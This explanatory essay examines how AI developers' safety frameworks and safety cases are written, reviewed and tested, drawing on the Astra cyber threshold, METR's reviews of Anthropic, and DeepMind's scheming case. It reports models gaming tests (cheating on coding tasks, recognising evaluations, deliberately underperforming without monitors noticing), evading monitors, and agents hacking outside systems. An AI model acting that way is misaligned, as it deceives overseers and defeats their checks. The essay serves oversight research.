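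The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. A voluntary code of practice sets out how they can comply. A developer that signs the code sends the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, explaining why the risks are acceptable, what would invalidate that reasoning, and how the company decided to go ahead. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed to considering at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

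OpenAI responds to these laws in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It covers models OpenAI has released and, for the risk that a model circumvents human oversight, some that OpenAI only uses internally. When OpenAI (2026) announced the document in May, it said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included practices that went beyond the law. Anthropic also addresses legal requirements in separate documents where they differ from its policy.

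These laws leave it mostly to developers to decide how safe is safe enough. California can fine a company for breaking its own published rules, so a written threshold can have legal consequences. But the risk of a fine also gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague thresholds, because it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to make a strong argument.

### The GPT-4o update: good scores and a bad feeling

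On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon found that it flattered them excessively. It also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, and on 2 May it published a long account of what had gone wrong.

By that account, the update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests. The company had also given it to a small share of users, and their reactions looked good compared with those of people using the old version. But some of the expert testers who talk to each model before release had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the checks OpenAI used to approve releases tested for flattery. The company chose to trust its measurements over a few testers' impressions and launched the update. It later called this the wrong decision.

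The testers, like Boisjoly on the night before Challenger's launch, had noticed something nobody had set out to measure, so they had no numbers to put against the good scores. The good scores were also weaker evidence than they seemed, because people tend to like flattery and OpenAI should have expected an over-flattering model to do well with users too.

A criterion set in advance would have helped only if somebody had already thought of flattery. OpenAI responded by treating problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the metrics are good. It also promised to test for flattery, but the first change matters more because the next problem will probably be something else that nobody is measuring. That change is hard to apply, though, because testers often find something odd about a new model, and OpenAI did not say how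 many of them would have to be uneasy, or how uneasy, to stop a release.

The harm was limited because OpenAI could withdraw the update within days. Decisions about the most dangerous capabilities may not be reversible.

### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI responded by restricting its research systems and pausing some training. Its next major model, Astra, was not involved.

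On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from new test results and expert assessments that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a goal.

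The Preparedness Framework already required OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The published framework contained no such standard. In April 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached this level, but it had not done so.

OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements and extended its monitoring to the rest. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI said it had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, and many other Astra tasks were waiting for more secure systems, but smaller experiments continued.

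The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. Two days later, 27 days after the first announcement, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that a limited set of organisations got it first and that paying ChatGPT customers would follow within days.

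As added safeguards, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably, set up monitoring that could stop its actions, and limited its most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that these limits would also hinder people defending their own systems.

### Did the threshold bind OpenAI?

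There is a good case that it did. OpenAI had defined the threshold 16 months earlier and kept the same definition in August, when a narrower one would have been convenient. It also acted as soon as it could not rule out the danger, which put the burden of proof on those who wanted to carry on. During Columbia's last flight, NASA's managers had put that burden on those who suspected danger.

The response also took substantial resources, with monitoring alone using computing power equal to roughly 20% of what it monitored. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on its own model over cybersecurity.

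The other reading is that OpenAI had fixed the threshold in advance but worked out the consequences afterwards. It wrote the Critical safeguards while it had a finished or nearly finished model it wanted to sell, and then judged for itself that they were good enough. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) reports that by 10 August OpenAI was already saying it would eventually release Astra.

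Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in one set of tests designed to get harmful cybersecurity help out of it, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI did not publish a minimum acceptable score, so an outsider can't tell whether 80% would have delayed the release. A medical trial would have the same problem if the researchers registered what they would measure but not how large an improvement would count as success.

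OpenAI disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and that models like it could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions. It was therefore relying partly on a safeguard that it knew had become less reliable, though it argued that the model was also less likely to misbehave. Six days after the release, it added to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model was reliable in every setting. Readers needed that caveat before the launch, as Columbia's managers had needed to hear about the limits of the Crater formula.

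Whether OpenAI broke its own rule depends on how one reads the rule. It applied to models that had reached the Critical threshold, and in August OpenAI said only that Astra might have. By the time OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had, it had new security requirements, and it could argue that these specified a Critical standard. A stricter reader would answer that the framework also required extreme caution with models forecast to reach the threshold, and that a company can't be said to have met a standard it has never published as one.

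It is also unclear how much of the slowdown the threshold caused. OpenAI attributes the two-week training pause mainly to the Hugging Face break-in, which would have forced some changes regardless of Astra's capabilities. The threshold's clearest effects are the restrictions on Astra's internal use and the conditions on its release.

The evidence changed both the timing and the terms of the release, so this review was not a ritual. But it is unknown whether any likely result would have led OpenAI to keep Astra from the public for a year, or permanently. The written rule made the company pause and investigate, but it gave much less guidance on when the company could resume.

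OpenAI said on 18 August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, and on 28 September that it was still working on a framework for the new training rules. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards from research to release, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would assess them from inside the company. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. The next Critical model may therefore arrive before there is a standard for it, as Astra did.

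### When a company changes its own thresholds

Astra's threshold stayed the same while the company was testing the model. Other rules have changed, and developers give reasons for the changes.

| Change | The company's reason | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024: Anthropic allows six months between full evaluations, up from three | The short interval led to rushed tests | Looser schedule, possibly better tests |
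| April 2025: OpenAI drops its "medium risk" ceiling for releases | It had not used the "low" and "medium" levels in practice | "Sufficiently minimize" replaces a rating |
| May 2025: Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders from a security standard | Few employees could steal a model, and the main danger was misuse by many users | Looser |
| February 2026: Anthropic stops promising acceptable risk regardless of competitors | A lone pause could leave the least careful developers in front | Looser |
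| July 2026: Anthropic clarifies its threshold for automated AI research | It wanted to capture only a dramatic acceleration | Fewer situations count |

Some of these changes are easy to defend. Developers wrote their first thresholds before anyone knew what the models would be like, and a bad test that nobody may change is a weak safeguard. Anthropic (2026) admitted in February that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed one threshold for AI research, and that doing so took assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still judged that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold, but it also published a report on the risk of sabotage by that model instead of relying on the judgment alone. When it is unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold, doing the extra work early is a better response than arguing about whether it has.

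OpenAI's change in April 2025 was also less drastic than it sounded, because the old ceiling applied to the risk left after safeguards. Even before the change, the company could have released a dangerous model if safeguards lowered its rating enough. Some experts praised the clearer risk categories, while others worried about the changes (Fortune, 2025).

Still, most of the changes in the table loosened the rules, and the company making each change was the one the rule was supposed to restrain. Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard covers eight days before it first applied that standard to a new model, Claude Opus 4. Its reason may be sound, but Mulloy also had an engineering reason each time he waived his launch constraint. Anthropic would have been more convincing if it had given its reason a year earlier, before it knew which requirements would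 be hard to meet.

The change of February 2026 is the most important because it affects what happens after a model crosses a threshold. A competitor's carelessness was no excuse for accepting more risk under the old policy, but it can now be part of the argument for going ahead. OpenAI's framework has had a similar clause since 2025, but with tighter conditions. OpenAI may relax its safeguards in response to a less careful competitor only if it rigorously confirms the situation, publicly says it is relaxing them, does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than that competitor.

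An exception based on competition could apply to almost every release, because each company can usually point to a competitor that is about to catch up. This is a problem even if both are right that one developer can't make the industry safe by stopping alone. Anthropic's requirement that the board and the Trust approve any use of the exception is therefore one of the most important checks in its policy, though the check's value will depend on whether they ever refuse.

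## What have reviewers found in AI developers' safety arguments?

AI developers make the final decision about their own safety arguments, but since 2025 outside researchers have checked several of these arguments in detail. The reviewers mostly accepted the conclusions, even though they sometimes found that the evidence didn't support them. The models were already in use by then, so the reviewers could improve an argument but couldn't have stopped the original release.

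### METR's three reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, has reviewed three of Anthropic's arguments. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) cover sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might hide weaknesses in code for a future model to exploit. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger of AI taking over scientific research, including research on AI itself.

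| | 2025 pilot | March 2026 | May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Time from start to final version | 10 weeks | 3 weeks | 7 weeks |
| Non-public material | Full report, internal review, test data, answers to a checklist, one interview | Full report, internal review, answers to over two dozen questions | Extra evidence, including the questions in a staff survey |
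| Effect of Anthropic's revisions | 23 issues became 12, some of them new | METR dropped 8 issues | METR dropped 2 issues |
| Did METR accept the conclusion? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not on Anthropic's evidence |

In the pilot, METR relied heavily on what Anthropic told it. It wrote a checklist of assumptions, for example that nobody had trained the model to conceal a dangerous ability, and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. It also asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers. By the time it published, METR had conducted only one interview, which revealed no substantial inconsistencies.

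The checklist still led to a correction. Claude writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Anthropic's monitors read this reasoning for signs of bad intentions. If training punishes suspicious reasoning, a model may learn to stop writing it down while still acting on it. Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first claim was probably an honest mistake, since Anthropic reported the correction itself, but nobody seems to have checked it closely enough before METR asked.

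METR's main remaining disagreement with Anthropic was about what Opus 4 could hide. Anthropic argued that the model could not reliably conceal its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that concealing a bad motive, or recognising a test, might be simple enough for the model to do without writing out its reasoning. METR accepted that the risk was low, largely because Opus 4 wasn't very capable.

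Anthropic (2025) largely agreed with the reviews and published its report without first resolving the remaining disagreements. It explained that its edits after the reviews had focused on describing the existing situation more clearly, not on adding safeguards. METR's work therefore made the document more accurate but had little immediate effect on the model's safety. The work may have had more effect later, because Anthropic also suggested ways to put less pressure on the reasoning of future models.

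### Models that recognise a test

By the March 2026 review, METR was most worried about evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. Anthropic had tested Opus 4.6 in many simulated scenarios, including some designed to tempt it to misbehave. METR expected the model to recognise that such scenarios were artificial. If it could, its good behaviour in them was weak evidence of how it would behave in real work. METR therefore rated itself "uncertain" about Anthropic's claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from the company's tests.

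METR also knew of bad behaviour that those tests had missed. On one set of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs, probably over twice as often as its predecessor, although the comparison wasn't rigorous. Cheating on a programming task is much less serious than plotting a catastrophe, but it suggested that other kinds of misbehaviour might have gone unnoticed too.

Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models at secretly completing suspicious side tasks. In a private answer to METR, it then said that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

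METR recommended that Anthropic monitor nearly all use of Claude Code, its programming tool, instead of 10%. At 10% coverage, a monitor would cover a single act of sabotage one time in ten, and would have about a 65% chance of covering at least one of ten independent acts. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz's (2026) long commentary on the company's August report, describes much wider monitoring by then, with one monitor covering all the written reasoning from most internal users of the most common tools for running AI agents. METR may have influenced this, although Anthropic also had its own reasons to monitor its models more closely.

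### Sixteen employees and a missing answer

Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work that the tests could no longer show its limits. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to argue that the model could not automate research. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software and tools around it. The most sceptical answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

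An employee who put the chance at 40% and one who put it at 0.1% would both have chosen "unlikely", so even a unanimous result could not have shown that the risk was very low.

In the first round of answers, three employees thought such a replacement was likely within three months, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The accurate result was that 15 of the 16 participants put the chance below 50% and the other participant's view was unknown.

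METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, the follow-up was biased, because apparently nobody checked whether any of the 11 people who first answered "unlikely" had misunderstood the question too. The survey also opened by telling employees that it would help rule a higher safety level in or out, and one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

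METR recommended a larger sample, more precise answers and neutral wording. The larger sample would probably help least. The employees work for the same company and use the same model, so they are likely to make similar mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, either 16 or 160 of them would provide less information than two independent judges, by the formula given earlier for separate written judgments.

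Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in Anthropic's argument. Anthropic reasoned that the risk was low because the model could not fully replace its researchers. METR pointed out that AI could speed up research dramatically without replacing everyone, for example by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. Anthropic also assumed that models would automate AI research before other sciences, so it treated AI research as an early warning for them. METR thought this assumption was likely to be true, but wanted to see an argument for it.

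### A true conclusion from a failed argument

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of science. Neither was part of Anthropic's argument. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the evidence in the original report alone.

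There is no contradiction here. An argument for safety fails if its evidence would probably have looked much the same for a dangerous model, but the model may be safe anyway. Suppose there was a 10% chance beforehand that Opus 4.6 had the dangerous ability. Suppose also that each piece of evidence had these chances of turning out to be reassuring:

| Evidence | If the model lacks the ability | If it has the ability | Chance that it has the ability, after this evidence |
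| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff survey | 95% | 80% | 9% |
| Months of public use without a credible report | 99% | 20% | 2% |

The survey hardly changes the estimate, and nearly all the reassurance comes from public use. That evidence helps someone judging the model in May, but Anthropic could not have had it when it released the model in February. The next model would be a bigger problem, because a similar survey could give the same result for a dangerous model, and there would not yet be months of public use as further evidence.

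METR expected Anthropic to correct the count and to mention that the question had assumed only "modest" improvements. By August, Anthropic had also built a test from real problems its staff had solved, leaving out those an earlier model could reliably diagnose. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score about 85%. Its most capable internal model, Model 2, scored 62.8%. The test is better evidence than the survey because it comes with a score that would be alarming, provided that Anthropic keeps to that figure when a model reaches it.

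Anthropic was even less confident in its safety argument than before. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company admitting that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

### Four person-months on DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers don't want. DeepMind first argues that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled person and situational awareness (a basic understanding of what it is and where it is operating). It then argues from test results that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

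*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six people examined this argument. Each spent about a day a week on it for three months, which adds up to roughly four months of full-time work for one person. They had no confidential material. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

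The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield helped to create, so their favourable view of the method isn't independent evidence that it works. Following Leveson's advice, they set out to show that the system was unsafe. Each reviewer first read the case alone and noted concerns. Two of them then searched every step for defeaters, each taking one branch of the argument and criticising the other's work.

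The reviewers found little evidence for the first step. DeepMind had assumed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and inferred that a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. It described its evidence as threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning. They offered two counterexamples in which nobody at the company had needed stealth to cause severe harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of at least $2 billion in Britain alone. In 2012 faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of unintended orders within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

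CrowdStrike is the better example because Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. Both events were also accidents. They show that one bad change can get past ordinary controls and do enormous damage, but a saboteur would still have to know which change to make and avoid suspicion while making it.

DeepMind's second step depended on its tests. The reviewers used Assurance 2.0's method to weigh the results and judged that they moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks. But they judged that the results only weakly supported the claim the case needed, that the model lacked such stealth in real use. They reached the same two judgments about situational awareness. The reviewers declined to put numbers on these opinions because the numbers would have been too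 subjective.

They also wrote three counter-cases against important parts of DeepMind's argument:

- **The tests cannot support the conclusion.** The model might have deliberately done badly on them, and the stealth tests were less independent of each other than their number suggested.
- **Human oversight may not work.** AI systems can produce more than people can review, and copies of a model can all make the same mistake at once. Reviewers also get tired of alerts and trust machines too readily.
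- **Testing the product is not enough.** In aviation and nuclear power, regulators also want assurance about how an organisation develops and runs its systems.

The third is the hardest for DeepMind to answer with better tests, but it applies to most AI safety cases. The reviewers also held that no amount of testing a model's behaviour can by itself justify a high-stakes decision when nobody understands how the model works inside, and this too applies to most safety cases. They accepted that the gaps reflected the state of the field and praised DeepMind for setting out its reasoning unusually clearly, which gave them more to criticise than a vaguer safety case would have.

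DeepMind's case left some of the most basic questions unanswered. It didn't define "severe harm", and it said it covered "internal deployment", which might mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the case had informed the decision to release Gemini 2.5 or was only a research exercise. They judged it by the standards for a release decision. If it was only a research exercise, those standards were unfair, and the review can't show whether the release decision was well founded.

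This was a single round of criticism, and the reviewers don't mention any change that DeepMind made as a result.

### The filters that were off for eleven months

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page Risk Report that corrected its previous one. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) explains what had gone wrong. Anthropic uses programs called classifiers to check conversations and block any help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the usual checks could not reveal the problem.

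Anthropic then had one of its models read every message people had sent on these platforms. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 came from red-teaming, in which people deliberately ask for harmful help to test a model's defences. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 of the red-teaming conversations. They found no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic judged it very unlikely that the gap had increased the danger to the public.

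That is probably right, but the sample of 30 conversations is a weak point. Anthropic admitted that a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its contractors, including as a red-teamer. A harmful request from a red-teamer would have looked like ordinary work. Suppose 19 of the 378 red-teaming conversations, or 5%, had been real attempts at misuse. A random sample of 30 would have had about a 20% chance of including none of them.

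In its February report, Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. It now rates the February risk as "low" instead of "very low". This was the same kind of mistake as in the Nimrod safety case, which credited part of the aircraft with a fire suppression system it didn't have. METR had reviewed only the section of the February report on automated research. Even a careful reader of the biological section would have had little chance of finding the gap, because the report left out the platforms where the safeguard was off.

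The company concluded that there was now an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". That conclusion is right, and it should lower confidence in safeguards unrelated to biology.

Anthropic had also changed its threshold for novel weapons. According to The Next Web, the old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, while the new one covers only AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic says its models may significantly help people trying to make these weapons but do not meet the new threshold. The narrower threshold may better identify the worst danger, but a reviewer who checked the models only against it would miss that they may have crossed the old one.

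### Claude reviews Anthropic

Anthropic also had one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, review its August report, and published the review. It gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or needlessly redacted anything the company knew. In the review, which took 24 minutes, Claude acknowledged the conflict of interest in assessing a report on Claude models and called the account candid and largely faithful.

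Claude also made three criticisms, The Next Web reports. First, it found one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". Second, it pointed out that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. A model that has trained on a test may do well on it without being any safer. Third, it objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that revealed a lot about its models' behaviour, when it could have published a less detailed version.

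Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said that the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time, but it published the report without doing so. The criticisms reached readers but apparently changed the argument little.

Claude could search far more of the company's records than METR had seen, which is an advantage in finding omissions. Staff can also check its criticisms against the same records. Its praise is much weaker evidence, because Mythos 5 was one of the models whose risk the report assessed, and a model with something to hide would also have called a reassuring report faithful.

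The review also disclosed that senior people at Anthropic had disagreed about whether to raise the company's rating of misalignment risk, the danger that a model acts harmfully on its own. Anthropic raised it from "very low" to "low" after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. The company said its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that it had become less certain of them.

### Conceding a doubt without changing the conclusion

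Mowshowitz welcomed the report, in which Anthropic admitted to more than he had expected. But he complained that at several points Anthropic accepted a version of his objections without changing its conclusion.

The clearest example concerns covert capabilities, a model's ability to plan or act without its overseers noticing. Anthropic argues that its models probably don't have strong covert capabilities, but concedes that it could be wrong and that many of its other claims would then fail too. Mowshowitz thinks the company doesn't give these concessions enough weight.

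He is also sceptical of Anthropic's argument that it would catch a model that repeatedly tried to do harm. In one evaluation, the company's models had unintended access to the internet on 141,006 occasions, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. This makes "we would have noticed" a much weaker argument, though it doesn't show that the company would miss a model trying to cause a catastrophe.

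Mowshowitz also questions Anthropic's ratings. Anthropic rates the overall risk as "very low", but rates one part of it, the risk that somebody deliberately builds misalignment into a model, as "low". The total can't be smaller than one of its parts, so "very low" could be correct only if Anthropic left that part out.

His complaint is a little too harsh, because Anthropic did raise its overall rating on account of uncertainty alone. He is inclined to call the risk "medium", though he agrees that a near-term catastrophe is unlikely. It is hard to say who is right, because "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definitions. A change from one rating to the next shows that the company has become more worried, but not how much more.

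Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an external review of the August report but did not. Mowshowitz would have asked for one for the next report at the latest.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's two reviews in 2026. It never did, and the only change it had METR make was to reword one minor point that revealed too much about how Anthropic trained its models. METR could tell people that a review was under way, so they would have noticed if it was never published. But a reviewer who knows that the company can block a report may soften it without being asked, and nobody outside would know.

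In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to the METR staff's reports but can't veto them. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

The four organisations that OpenAI chose in November are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with the company. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

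Evaluators who work inside a company should be able to find problems that its reports don't show. According to Mowshowitz, a METR staff member tested Anthropic's monitoring from the inside before the October arrangement and found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those the company already knew about. An evaluator with broad access might also have come across the contractor platforms, which no report mentioned. An agreed scope could prevent such discoveries if it covers only the risks that the company has already thought of.

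Delays could matter more than redactions. Astra was released 27 days after OpenAI's first warning, so even a one-month delay could hold back an evaluator's warning until after the release.

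## How should a review of an AI safety case be run and tested?

Much of the evidence on how to run a review comes from spacecraft, courtrooms, journals and classrooms. AI developers can use it, but some of the lessons apply less well to their products because AI systems differ from spacecraft. A sensible procedure would combine the best-supported formats. Nobody has tested such a combination as a whole, so a developer that adopted one would also need a way to test whether it works.

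### How far the lessons carry over

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days. The space shuttle flew more often before the Challenger accident, about once every ten weeks. But those flights reused one design, whereas a major release is usually a new model with abilities that nobody has fully measured. Lessons that depend on a long record of the same system, such as the comparison of O-ring damage with temperature, therefore apply less well to AI models. Slow analysis is also harder to fit in. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case took three months, nearly as long as the gap between releases.

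A developer can sometimes withdraw a model after release. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update within days. Access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 stopped on 12 June 2026 after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 — System Card*. When withdrawal is easy and the possible harm is small, there is less reason to put the whole burden of proof on those who want to release. The findings about ordinary software, such as the advice to release changes in small steps, also become more relevant. But a developer can't recall a stolen model, or undo damage a model did inside the company before release.

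Rocket engineers also have a better theory of how their systems fail than AI developers do. Boisjoly could explain why a cold seal would close slowly, and engineers could have tested a full joint at 31°F. AI developers have no comparable theory of why a model that behaves well on one task will behave well on another. This makes it harder to set criteria in advance, because the team may choose the wrong measurement. It also makes it harder to score a decision part by part, because the list of parts may be incomplete. A safety case can also go out of date quickly. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* points out that developers are working to give models many of the abilities that could undermine DeepMind's argument.

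Unlike an O-ring, an AI model may be able to recognise a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, discusses "metagaming", or reasoning about how the model will be graded or monitored as well as about the task. A critical forum post, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, says that Astra did this in about half the runs of one contrived test. That doesn't prove Astra would otherwise have behaved worse. But OpenAI also found that Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could deliberately do badly in tests without the monitors noticing. Alongside its caveat about Astra's alignment tests, OpenAI advised readers to take its findings on evaluation awareness into account.

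This reduces the value of passing a test, even if the team fixed the pass mark beforehand. Suppose that a safe model has a 95% chance of passing and a dangerous one 40%, and that the two are equally likely at the start. A pass raises the chance that the model is safe from 50% to 70%. Now suppose that the dangerous model recognises the test half the time and always passes when it does. Its chance of passing rises to 70%, and a pass raises the chance that the model is safe only to

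$$\frac{0.95}{0.95+0.70}\approx 58\%$$

Tasks based on real work are probably harder to recognise as tests. OpenAI also ran a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor.

### Fixing the criteria

Suppose a developer has built Heron, a model that writes and runs code for customers. The developer wants to claim that Heron will not deliberately put security holes in the customers' software.

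Before testing begins, the safety team writes down what would count as a failure, and someone who doesn't answer to the product's managers has to agree. They require Heron to complete 3,000 tasks copied from real use without one confirmed act of sabotage. The monitor that checks Heron's work must also catch at least 90 of 100 acts of sabotage that staff have planted. If Heron mentions being tested in more than 5% of its runs, the team can't count its good behaviour as evidence.

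Writing this down early shows how much the test could prove. If Heron sabotages a fraction $p$ of its tasks, the chance of seeing no sabotage in $n$ tasks is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Even a perfect result over 3,000 tasks therefore can't rule out sabotage in one task per 1,000. If customers gave Heron 100,000 tasks a day, that rate could mean 100 acts of sabotage daily. The team learns this while it still has time to plan a larger test or a better monitor.

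Heron behaves well in all 3,000 tasks, but the monitor catches only 84 of the 100 planted acts of sabotage. An engineer argues that most of the 16 misses were trivial. She may be right, but if the team can reclassify misses after seeing them, it no longer has a criterion. The team has to improve the monitor and test it on 100 new acts. The improved monitor catches 92.

The board's freedom to stop a release that has met its criteria matters more for AI than for rockets, because so much of what could go wrong with AI is unknown.

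### Checking the safeguards in the running system

Next, an engineer checks that the safeguards are working everywhere people can use Heron. He gets the list of places from the company's access records, because the safety case might have left one out, as Anthropic's report did with the contractor platforms where its classifiers were off. In each place he runs a harmless piece of code that the monitor should flag, then looks for the flag in the logs. On one tool used by the company's own staff, no flag appears, so the company has to connect the monitor before the review continues.

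The main support for this step comes from failures like that one and the Nimrod's imaginary fire suppression system. There is also indirect evidence from an experiment by Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, which planted errors in scientific papers and had AI systems review them. Some errors misrepresented other papers. In astrophysics, a system that had to fetch and read the cited papers caught 47% of these, while no other system caught more than 27%. It had no such lead in machine learning, apparently because the AI models already knew that literature better. A safety reviewer's situation is more like the astrophysics case, because general knowledge can't tell them whether a company's monitor is switched on.

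Many large organisations give this kind of work to internal audit, which checks the organisation's controls and reports directly to the board. Gomez and colleagues describe how auditors at an AI developer could examine the model, the systems around it (such as logging and access controls), and how the company makes decisions. Audits of the model give the most direct evidence of danger, but they need scarce specialists, can delay releases and go out of date quickly. The surrounding systems change more slowly, and ordinary IT auditors have many of the skills needed to check them. Internal audit would therefore be well suited to testing Heron's monitor.

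Gomez and colleagues see advantages in having an in-house head of audit bring in outside specialists, because the company can then restrict the most sensitive information to a few people and still have some independent scrutiny. More frequent audits keep the findings current but take more of the developers' time. These proposals draw on auditing standards and practice in other industries, and nobody has tested them against an alternative at an AI developer. An audit department could also fall into the habit Power described of checking procedures instead of the work.

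### Judging alone and arguing the opposite

Five reviewers now read Heron's safety case separately. Each writes down how likely its main claim is to be false, which step is weakest and what would change their mind. They do this before seeing the company's risk rating, as the reviewers of DeepMind's case suggest. Those reviewers thought that assessing the case individually and then discussing it produced a wider range of ideas.

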